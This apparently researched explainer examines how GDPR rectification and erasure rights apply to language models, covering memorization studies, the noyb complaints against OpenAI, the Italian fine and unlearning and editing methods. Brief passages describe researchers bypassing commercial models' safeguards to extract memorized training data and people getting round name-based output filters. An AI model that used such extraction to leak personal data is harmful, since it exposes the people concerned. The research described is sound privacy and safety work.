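# The GDPR rights to erasure and rectification and trained AI models

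## What do the two rights require, and why does a trained model not fit them?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in application since 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. Among other rights, a data subject can have false data corrected (the right to rectification, Article 16) and, on certain grounds, have data deleted (the right to erasure, Article 17, better known as the right to be forgotten). Both rights are easy to apply to a record, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, keep no records of people, even though they learn from huge collections of text that contain a great deal about real people.

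Anna Keller, an invented customer, was born on 14 March 1981, but an online shop has recorded the year as 1918. The date is one field in one row of the shop's database. An employee can search for her name and correct the year, and every screen that uses the field will then show 1981. Deleting the date is just as quick, except in backups. The situation is different if a web page with her date of birth was also in the training text of a language model. Nobody at the company can open the model and search for Keller. When asked when she was born, the model may give the right date, a wrong one, or a different one each time, and none of these answers comes from a field that an employee could correct or delete.

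### What the law asks

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) applies whether or not anyone complains. Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is processed for. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data, which is the shop in the first case and OpenAI in the case of ChatGPT. The controller must also be able to show that it complies.

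Article 16 turns this duty into a right that individuals can invoke. Keller can demand the correction of inaccurate data "without undue delay", and can have incomplete data completed, for instance by a supplementary statement. The article itself requires only that the data be wrong or incomplete, and it lists no exceptions.

Erasure is narrower. Under Article 17(1) she needs one of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it had;
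- she withdraws her consent, and no other legal basis remains;
- she objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (against direct marketing, the objection is enough);
- the processing was unlawful;
- EU or national law requires the erasure;
- the controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

People whose details a company scraped from the web have usually given no consent to withdraw, so the grounds for erasure most likely to matter for training data are objection and unlawful processing. Even where one of these grounds applies, Article 17(3) removes the right as far as the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair. Irish law adds further restrictions, as Ireland's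 Data Protection Commission notes in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

Article 12 gives the controller one month to report what it has done about a request, and two more if the requests are complex or numerous. If it does nothing, it must explain why within the first month and say that the person can complain or sue. The controller must handle requests free of charge, unless it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

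Article 19 also obliges the controller to tell each recipient of the data about any correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A shop might have to tell a delivery firm, but the provider of a model that others have downloaded and adapted could have to tell a great many companies. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, point out that participants in such a chain typically know only those one step away from them.

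A person who cannot resolve a request with the controller can complain to a data protection authority, the independent national regulator. In cross-border cases, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The national authorities agree on common opinions and guidelines through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

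### How training stores a fact

A language model is, roughly, an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really follows. For example, if the text reads "Anna Keller was born on 14 March" and the model gave "14" a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9. If the probability were 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.7. The software calculates which way to move each weight to lower the penalty, moves them all a little, and repeats the process on the next stretch, through trillions of tokens.

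So Keller's web page slightly changes a vast number of weights, and later pages change the same weights again. No single weight represents her date of birth. Whatever remains of it only makes "14 March" more probable after certain words. The same weights also help to produce other people's birthdays and German grammar. Feretzakis, Vagena and colleagues (2025), in *GDPR and Large Language Models*, describe the result as abstract representations that nobody can readily interpret.

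The classic target of the right to be forgotten is the search engine, which keeps an index that points to outside documents. Its operator can therefore remove the link between a name and a web address (Staufer, 2025, *What Should LLMs Forget?*). A trained model has no links back to its training text. Researchers can sometimes identify layers that contribute to the recall of a given fact, but this is much less precise than locating a field in a database row.

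Searching the training text instead does not help much either. A model may have retained nothing of a page it trained on, and it may produce statements that no page contained, which is why Graßhoff and colleagues insist that a controller has to examine the model itself. However, Article 12(2) excuses a controller that demonstrates it cannot identify the data subject, and guidance from the French authority, CNIL, suggests that model developers will often be able to demonstrate this. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that reading the exemption broadly would create a dangerous loophole.

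### When the fact was in the training text

A model has memorized Keller's date if it retains the date specifically enough for someone to extract it. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, using only ordinary queries. According to *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), the model was OpenAI's GPT-2 and the sequences included individuals' names and addresses. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of commercial systems and extracted such sequences at scale. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews this line of work.

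It is harder to measure how often models memorize text than to show that they do, because a good model can also guess a passage correctly. To control for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and of 5,000 passages from entries dated after it. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the old passages, but also for 1.84% of the new ones, which it should not have seen in training. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore not evidence of memorization. Over 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single passage that was in the training text after all. Long exact matches are therefore good evidence of memorization, but they are rare for ordinary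 Wikipedia text. Earlier estimates for other models and data range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

A model can also memorize more text than anyone could practically extract from it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The hardest remaining passage to extract would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second is several times the age of the universe. Whether memorized text that can't practically be extracted matters legally depends on whether weights count as personal data, which is disputed.

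Results for novels may not apply to personal details such as birthdays, though. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested models on 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from a public training collection, giving them the text that came before each one. Pythia-6.9b, which has 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest model tested, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%. Email addresses were reproduced most often, at nearly 20% in the larger model, while the rates for phone numbers were mostly in the low single digits.

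The best evidence on the effect of repetition in training text comes from the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which are public and are in the training text of several open models. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, sent a total of 315,000 prompts to seven such models and checked every email address the models returned. They recovered 0.2% of the addresses that occurred once in the training text, 0.7% of those that occurred 6 to 13 times, 2.5% of those that occurred 14 to 49 times, and 26.9% of those that occurred 50 or more times. Larger models also produced more real addresses. In runs of 5,000 prompts with a blank email header, a Pythia model with 160 million weights produced 6 real addresses per run, while one with 1.4 billion weights that differed only in size produced 263.

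Both effects make sense given how training works. Each repetition of a string adjusts the weights in the same direction, so the adjustments add up. A string that occurs once produces only one adjustment, which later text can partly undo. A larger model has more capacity to store particular strings.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether such experiments show memorization. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, they tested multilingual models in 32 languages and found that when a model answered correctly, the prompt usually contained strong clues. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The prompts for these overlapped heavily with the answers, containing a person's name that reappears in the email address or a fax number one or two digits away from the phone number. When they excluded prompts with strong clues,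 the success rate fell to almost zero.

This objection is serious for the 13.6% figure, because Subramani and colleagues also prompted with the preceding text and did not control for clues in it. It is weaker against the Enron results. A blank header contains no one's name, and although a model could guess some real addresses by following the pattern first.last@enron.com (as Makhlouf and colleagues concede), guessing alone would hardly favour addresses that occur 50 times over addresses that occur once by a factor of more than 100. Models most likely do memorize personal details, mostly those that the training text repeats many times. It is unknown how far the rates apply to current commercial models, because these experiments need public training text and so use small, older models.

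A model can also retain facts about a person without retaining any exact wording. Staufer tested this with 200 people from Wikidata, a public database. The test checked whether models rated a true statement about a person's occupation, birthplace, citizenship, language or sex as more probable than 100 false alternatives, after correcting for what the name alone suggests. Llama 3.1-8B scored 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones on a strict count, which gives a fact less credit if it surfaces under only some phrasings. When a fact counted if any one phrasing worked, the score for well-known people rose above 80%.

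### When the fact was never there

If Keller is a private person with a single mention on the web, her real date of birth is probably hard to extract from a model. The model is more likely to give a false date as if it were fact, an error called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

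Their explanation is statistical and concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that makes them into assistants. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model must guess any date that was not in its training text. Suppose the text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these statements concern people whose birthday occurs only once. By an old estimate of Alan Turing's, that share, 20%, is roughly the chance that the next birthday drawn from the same source would belong to someone new. The 200 single mentions serve only to estimate this chance. The model may well get some of them right, and the errors come from people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. For each of these people, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A base model still gives a date because it imitates its training text, in which people state birthdays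 far more often than they admit to not knowing them.

The formal result holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays it reads:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

s is the share of single mentions, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match those of real text. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With a million examples, the lower bound falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) need not have an error rate much above s, so s is a fair estimate of the error rate as well as a floor.

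The assumptions favor the model in one respect, since they treat the training text as free of errors. Real text contains errors, and a model can memorize a false date as easily as a true one. Other assumptions are stricter, requiring that the facts have no pattern at all and that δ be small. Standard training on text tends to make δ small, but later training can undo this. An earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and "I don't know" answers. Without a further assumption, its general bound also becomes vacuous once the training text is too large relative to the pool of unseen statements, as *Innovation* (2026) notes.

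A finished product can still avoid hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. They attribute the persistence of hallucination largely to the tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model can score higher by guessing. A company that has to take every reasonable step towards accuracy therefore can't simply cite the theorem to excuse its model's errors.

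For the two rights, an invented date is the stranger case. The GDPR's definition of personal data does not require the information to be true, and Article 16 exists precisely for data that are false. But if no page ever stated Keller's birthday, there is no page to remove from the training text, and training a new model without her data would leave the gap that produced the guess. To correct the answer, the company would first have to obtain her real date of birth. (A wrong birthday was also the subject of a 2024 complaint against OpenAI by the Austrian privacy group noyb.)

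Someone who sees only a model's output cannot tell an invented detail from a memorized one. In one of the Enron experiments, a model with 1.3 billion weights wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run. Makhlouf and colleagues could match 27 of them to real addresses in the Enron emails, but only because they had the training text.

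## What happened when people asked OpenAI to correct or delete?

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint left out his name, but Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to disclose what data it held about him.

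OpenAI refused. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could not correct the date. It said it could block information on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him, true or false. noyb adds that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, where the data came from or who received it.

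A total block might suit a private person like Anna Keller. For a public figure, it would also hide his work, which others have a legitimate interest in reading about, and Article 17(3) protects that interest. noyb argues that a system that cannot produce accurate results about individuals must not generate data about them at all. It also makes a narrower complaint, that ChatGPT kept inventing birthdays instead of telling users that it lacked the date. Telling them so would not harm anyone's access to information or require OpenAI to teach the model the right date.

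The Austrian authority never ruled on the complaint. It tried to broker a settlement in May 2024 and said it would send the case to Ireland if that failed. In June OpenAI answered the request for access, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish DPC on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after filing. In December 2025 noyb still listed it as pending.

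### How OpenAI described its procedure

The account of OpenAI's reasons for refusing Schrems comes from noyb, the opposing party, but it fits what the company was telling the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, at about the same time. On 30 March 2023, the Garante had temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT made false statements about people. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. Two of them required OpenAI to offer online tools to anyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT. One tool was for objecting to the use of their data in training, and the other was for having inaccurate data in ChatGPT's answers corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, deleted.

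The Garante thus treated deletion as the fallback where correction fails. By the end of April OpenAI had put up a form for objections and deletion requests. It said it was still looking into correction, though people could send requests by email or through the same form. OpenAI later confirmed that non-users had no way to opt out before the Garante stepped in, so the order did change something for them.

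*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the decision that closed the Italian case, records how OpenAI said it handled requests in 2023 and 2024. If someone reported a false statement, OpenAI tried to correct it through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. If that did not work, OpenAI used an output filter to keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. People who wanted data deleted could give their reasons on a form, and OpenAI weighed the request against any competing rights. If the request succeeded, ChatGPT would no longer return the data in conversations, and OpenAI would filter it out of the training text for future models.

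Deletion in this sense leaves the current model's weights unchanged. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI argued that data should count as "dematerialized" once the company has converted it into tokens for training. This argument is technically weak, because tokenization replaces pieces of text with numbers from a fixed list, and anyone with the list can turn them back into text. The models that reproduced Enron email addresses were also trained on tokens. OpenAI also stressed that ChatGPT does not retrieve data from a database, which is a better argument but only explains why deletion is difficult.

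Schrems's request failed at both steps of the correction procedure. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and its filter was too crude to remove the date alone. (How such filters work, and whether fine-tuning can correct a single fact, are technical questions in their own right.)

### An invented murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or been in the news, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in Trondheim in December 2020, had tried to murder the third, and had received the maximum sentence of 21 years. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, nobody has ever accused Holmen of any crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story is close to a real one in his family.

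The true details make the story more believable to anyone who knows Holmen a little. They also make it hard to argue that the answer was about an imaginary person with the same name. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had memorized the details or guessed them.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. OpenAI had told the Garante in 2023 that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people who are not public figures. Such a refusal would have prevented the accusation against Holmen.

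noyb relies only on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), not on the individual rights in Articles 16 and 17. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine.

Of the two parts of the main order, deleting the saved conversation is much easier than fine-tuning the model. A saved conversation is an ordinary record, and OpenAI can delete it much as the online shop can delete Keller's date of birth. Fine-tuning is supposed to change what the model says in future conversations, however the question is worded. It also requires OpenAI to decide what an accurate answer about a private person would be. Unless Holmen wants his family life in the model, the best answer is probably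 that ChatGPT has no reliable information about him.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had released a newer model that searches the web. noyb concedes that this may make the murder story less likely to recur, but objects that the original conversation still exists. Web search lets the model draw on current pages, but it does not by itself remove whatever tendency in the weights produced the story. The story could recur when the model answers without searching, though nobody has shown that it would, and the newer model may have different weights. The change came with a general product update, and Holmen has no assurance that a later update will not undo it.

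OpenAI warns users in its terms that its output may not accurately reflect real people or facts. noyb reads the warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. OpenAI relied on similar warnings in its defence in Italy, arguing that it had never presented ChatGPT as a source of accurate information.

The best guidance on this point comes from a taskforce that the EDPB set up in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. According to the Garante's summary of the May 2024 report, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes the data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information, but found that users are likely to take the answers as accurate. OpenAI must therefore explain how unreliable the answers are, but such a disclaimer does not release it from the accuracy principle. The taskforce called its views preliminary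 and did not settle which further steps would be reasonable.

noyb also tried to keep the case out of Ireland. It directed the complaint at the American company alone and argued that the Dublin office was "just a pro forma office" with no real power over the model. A LinkedIn search had turned up 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer support. The attempt failed, and by 30 June 2025 the DPC was the lead authority. The case page kept by noyb still listed the complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, with no entry after that June.

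### A complaint that the DPC closed

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has closed at least one other complaint against OpenAI. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution*, dated 9 May 2025, concerns a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, and for the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. The person was dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to the DPC in April 2024.

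After the DPC intervened, OpenAI sent the complainant a copy of the personal data it held and more information about its training. The complainant replied that the system still did not give people easy access to their data, and raised the right to object to its use for training. In November 2024, OpenAI replied that its training text is unstructured and has no index by person like a search engine's. It can search the text for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this will not find everything that relates to someone. It had searched for the complainant's verified email address and found nothing. In response to the objection, it promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

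The DPC asked the complainant to reply by a set deadline if this did not satisfy them. It heard nothing further, so it treated the complaint as withdrawn, as Irish law allows.

This began as an access request and later came to include an objection. A successful objection is one of the six grounds for erasure, so the outcome indicates what OpenAI was prepared to do for someone in that position. It is poor evidence of what the law requires, because the DPC did not decide whether filtering future training text satisfies Article 17. The record also mentions no test of what the existing models would say about the complainant. The search was narrow too, since it would miss a web page that gives a person's name and employer but no email address. Such a page might well pass the filter for the next model as well.

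OpenAI's promise to keep data out of new training runs still has some value because the company regularly replaces its models. If the filter recognizes the data, it should gradually disappear from the models people use. But this doesn't help someone who wants a false statement to stop now. It also doesn't help someone like Holmen, because the false claim that he was convicted of murder was presumably never in the training text.

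### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Garante came closer than any other authority to ruling on whether ChatGPT's false statements violate the GDPR. In January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle, along with several other rules, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. But no part of the fine was for inaccuracy:

- €9 million was for failing to show that OpenAI had identified a legal basis for training before ChatGPT's launch, for inadequate privacy information and for missing age checks;
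- €5.68 million was for failing to run an information campaign as the Garante had ordered in 2023, which was meant to tell Italians, among other things, how to get their data deleted;
- €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of a data breach.

The Garante made no finding on whether OpenAI breached the accuracy principle, though summaries of the decision can suggest otherwise. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) at first lists the principle among the violations, but later explains that the Garante could not proceed on it because of limits on its jurisdiction. OpenAI had a recognized establishment in Ireland from 15 February 2024, and the Garante considered itself competent only for violations that were complete by then. Because OpenAI was still working on the accuracy of its models, the Garante classed the alleged breach as continuing and sent the file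 to the DPC.

The Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Its *Sentenza* (2026) upholds the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and does not examine the other nine. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that if a company acquires an EU establishment while a case against it is under way, the case must move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante had opened its case lawfully in January 2024, but Ireland became responsible in February and the Garante did not decide until November.

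The Garante had argued that this rule covers only continuing violations, because the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" such violations. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that a judge should not have to examine the merits of a case to determine which authority may hear it. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a post on the European Law Blog, calls this reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement for the period of ChatGPT's launch.

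The dispute over jurisdiction makes little difference to the question of accuracy, because the Garante and the court agree that a continuing violation falls under Ireland's jurisdiction. The court neither cleared OpenAI of producing false personal data nor found that it broke the law by doing so. It also did not annul the separate 2023 order that led to the tools for objection and deletion. An appeal was still possible in March 2026. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) listed none as of 21 November, but the Garante may have filed one.

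Other national investigations have produced even less. Poland's authority opened one after security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented biographical details about him, and the French authority received at least five complaints. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. The same commentary argues that informal pressure achieved more than fines. In 2024, for instance, the DPC persuaded Meta to delay training models on Europeans' public posts by almost a year.

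On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* that several technology companies, which it did not name, had promised not to train AI models on private messages. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, but did not address correcting or erasing personal data in models already trained.

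## Can one person's data be removed from a model or corrected in it?

The surest way to remove Anna Keller's date of birth from a model is to delete her page from the training text and train a new model from scratch. To correct the date instead, the developer would replace the page with a corrected one and retrain. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak describes retraining from scratch as the method that implements both rights effectively. The EDPB commissioned this expert report and published it in January 2025, but the views are Shrishak's own.

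### Retraining, in full or in part

Retraining a large model occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, and the next request would start the process again. The developer must also still have the training text. In practice, retraining therefore serves mostly as the standard for judging machine unlearning methods that need less computation. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the text, so even two retrained models will differ. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore ask only that a method produce the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as training without the data would.

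Retraining does little to prevent hallucination. If the only page with Keller's correct birthday is removed from the training data, the retrained model has no source for the date and may generate a false one. Correcting the page instead may not fix this either, because models rarely memorize a detail that appears only once.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of retraining that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. If Keller's page is in one shard, only one model has trained on it. The developer retrains that model without it, using about 5% of the computation needed for full retraining. If the developer saved copies of each model during training, retraining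 can restart from the last copy made before her page was used, which reduces the computation further.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Sixty requests spread at random affect 20 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) shards on average, which is about 19 of the 20, so a company that handles them together saves almost nothing. By the same arithmetic, a detail about one person that occurs on 50 pages will be in 18 or 19 of the shards on average, and in the Enron experiments models were most likely to reproduce strings that occurred at least that often. As Shrishak notes, a developer can put the data that people are likely to want deleted into one shard, but must find it before training.

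Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards on classification models. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder collection of images in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA cannot remove data used in that earlier training.

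Language models resemble the ImageNet case. They need enormous amounts of text, and a model trained on a twentieth of it would be much weaker. All 20 models would also have to run for every token. With more shards, each deletion would require less retraining, but, as *SoK* (2026) points out, there would be more models to train and maintain. SISA also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with a model already trained without it.

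### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods keep the existing weights and train them a little further, partly in reverse. The basic version looks for the weights that minimize

−L(θ; F) + λL(θ; R)

Here θ stands for the weights. F is the forget set, such as Keller's page, and R is the retain set, a sample of text that the model should handle as well as it did before. L is the penalty that training normally lowers, averaged over the text. λ sets how much preserving R matters relative to forgetting F. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the penalty on F rises. Unlearning might, for example, cut the probability of "14" as the day of Keller's birth from 0.5 to 0.001.

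The penalty on F has no upper limit, so the software can keep making the date less likely while damaging everything else that the same weights do. A larger λ protects the rest of the model but may leave the date in place. A common variant, negative preference optimization, makes smaller changes once the text has become much less likely than it was in the original model. All these methods need very little computation compared with retraining.

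Two benchmarks from 2024 showed how poorly the early methods worked. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained two small models on them. It then tested four methods for removing 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, comparing the results with a model never trained on those authors. With two authors to remove, a statistical test could still distinguish every unlearned model from the comparison model (p < 0.05). With more authors, some models passed the test but were useless. One unlearned model answered a question about an author's career with a phrase that trailed off into "running running running". In one run examined closely, answers about the other invented authors suffered most, answers about real authors less, and general knowledge hardly at all.

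*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights that had trained on BBC articles or the Harry Potter books. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. On the news articles, the original model scored 63.9 on the material to be forgotten (F) and 55.2 on the rest (R), while a model retrained without F scored 33.1 and 55.0. The retrained model still scored above zero on F because a model can get part of an answer right by guessing. Raising the penalty on F alone brought both scores to 0. Adding ordinary training on R gave 31.0 and 27.3, so the model forgot about as much as it should have but lost half of what it should have kept. The gentlest version of negative preference optimization gave 49.0 and 45.4, so the model forgot too little and still lost some of what it should have kept. The damage tended to grow with each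 of four successive requests, which is a serious problem for a company that gets requests every day.

Methods have improved since then. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) lowers a token's probability only while it is clearly higher than those of the model's next-best alternatives, and stops once few such tokens remain. On TOFU and MUSE, it matched the trade-offs of older methods with a fraction of the computation. Larger models forgot about as much and lost less of their other knowledge, which is encouraging for commercial systems. The method also limits the chance of exact reproduction. If 8 tokens of a 10-token string each have a probability of at most 0.1, the chance that the model produces the whole string is at most 1 in 100 million. However, a single token such as "14" can still have a probability of up to 0.1,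 so the method protects long passages much better than birthdays.

These methods may not remove a fact in every form. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using direct questions and six kinds of indirect ones. After one method, a 14-billion-weight model lost 80% of its accuracy on direct questions and none on questions that required reasoning backwards from a consequence. A model might therefore no longer give Keller's date of birth but still answer correctly when asked whether she was old enough to vote in 2000.

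Data that seemed gone can also come back. In one test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's accuracy on forgotten data fell from 78.9% to 0 and returned to 78.2% after further training, though four other attempts to recover the data failed. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists such a return better than older ones, but not as well as retraining. A company that removes a person's data on request should therefore test the model again after each update.

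The most demanding recent test of unlearning is in Gulati and Wunder's *Deletion You Can Check* (2026). To pass, an unlearned model's results on the forgotten texts had to look like its results on texts it had never seen, and had to change at least half as much as a retrained model's. Its results on other texts had to stay almost the same. None of the settings they tried for three methods passed. They also found that a common way of testing can fail even a retrained model. This happened on a collection of books, because the books used for comparison differed from the forgotten ones in more than whether the model had been trained on them. Some of the failures and successes in earlier studies may therefore be due to the test rather than the unlearning method. Gulati and Wunder used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so unlearning might work better on larger commercial models. But they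 knew exactly which texts to remove, and a company that has trained on trillions of tokens from the web usually doesn't.

### When there is nothing to unlearn

The usual definition of unlearning assumes that the fact came from the training text. If the model invented a person's birthday, the forget set F (the training data to be unlearned) is empty, so the definition is met without any change to the model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that a request that matches no known training data needs its own explicit target.

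One option is to put the false answer into F. This makes "3 July" less likely, but the formula does not determine what replaces it, as Di Gennaro and colleagues point out about such methods in general. If the model has not learned the right date, 363 of the 364 remaining dates are wrong too. It makes more sense to train the model to answer that it does not know, which is one of the four methods in TOFU. Xu and colleagues object that a refusal does not show that a fact is gone. That matters for a memorized fact but not for an invented one, because "I don't know" is all the person could want from a model without the right date.

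### Editing a single fact

Model editing, which replaces a fact, is the closest thing to rectification. In the best-known method, ROME, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) treat a middle layer as a kind of lookup table that maps a pattern of numbers representing a person to another pattern carrying facts about them. The developer finds a layer that strongly affects the answer and calculates which output pattern would make the model give the right date. They then make a small change to one block of weights to link Keller's name to that pattern. This takes little computation. If the company knows the right date, the method works in principle whether the old date was memorized or invented.

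Editing does not necessarily erase the old date. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the earlier association. If the year of birth changes from 1918 to 1981, Keller's age and school years should also change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that edited models often failed to update related facts like these, so a model might give the right year and still describe her as over a hundred years old.

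Model editing has a mixed record when many facts must be changed. A successor to ROME inserted thousands of facts in a single batch, but real correction requests arrive one after another. Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that under successive edits, models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then abruptly broke down. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested single edits under realistic conditions and measured a success rate of 38.5%, where earlier studies had reported about 96%. Newer methods tolerate more edits, but nobody has shown that a commercial model could be corrected for years without damage.

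### Measures outside the weights

An output filter checks a model's answers before the user sees them, without changing the model itself. It can look for a fixed string, such as a name, or use a second model to judge whether an answer contains something forbidden. It requires few resources, takes effect immediately and works equally well on memorized and invented statements. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* calls it the solution AI companies seem to have adopted. Whether it can satisfy Article 17 is disputed.

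In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment; and Guido Scorza, a board member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted the block on that name.

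The filter matched only the name, so it affected everyone who shared it. ChatGPT could not have drafted a CV for another Brian Hood or sorted a class register that included a David Mayer. A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with a particular accusation, but it would have to recognize every wording of that accusation. Graßhoff and colleagues note that people have repeatedly found ways around such filters, and see them mainly as an emergency measure. A filter for Keller also requires the company to keep her name on a list, even though she asked it to delete her data.

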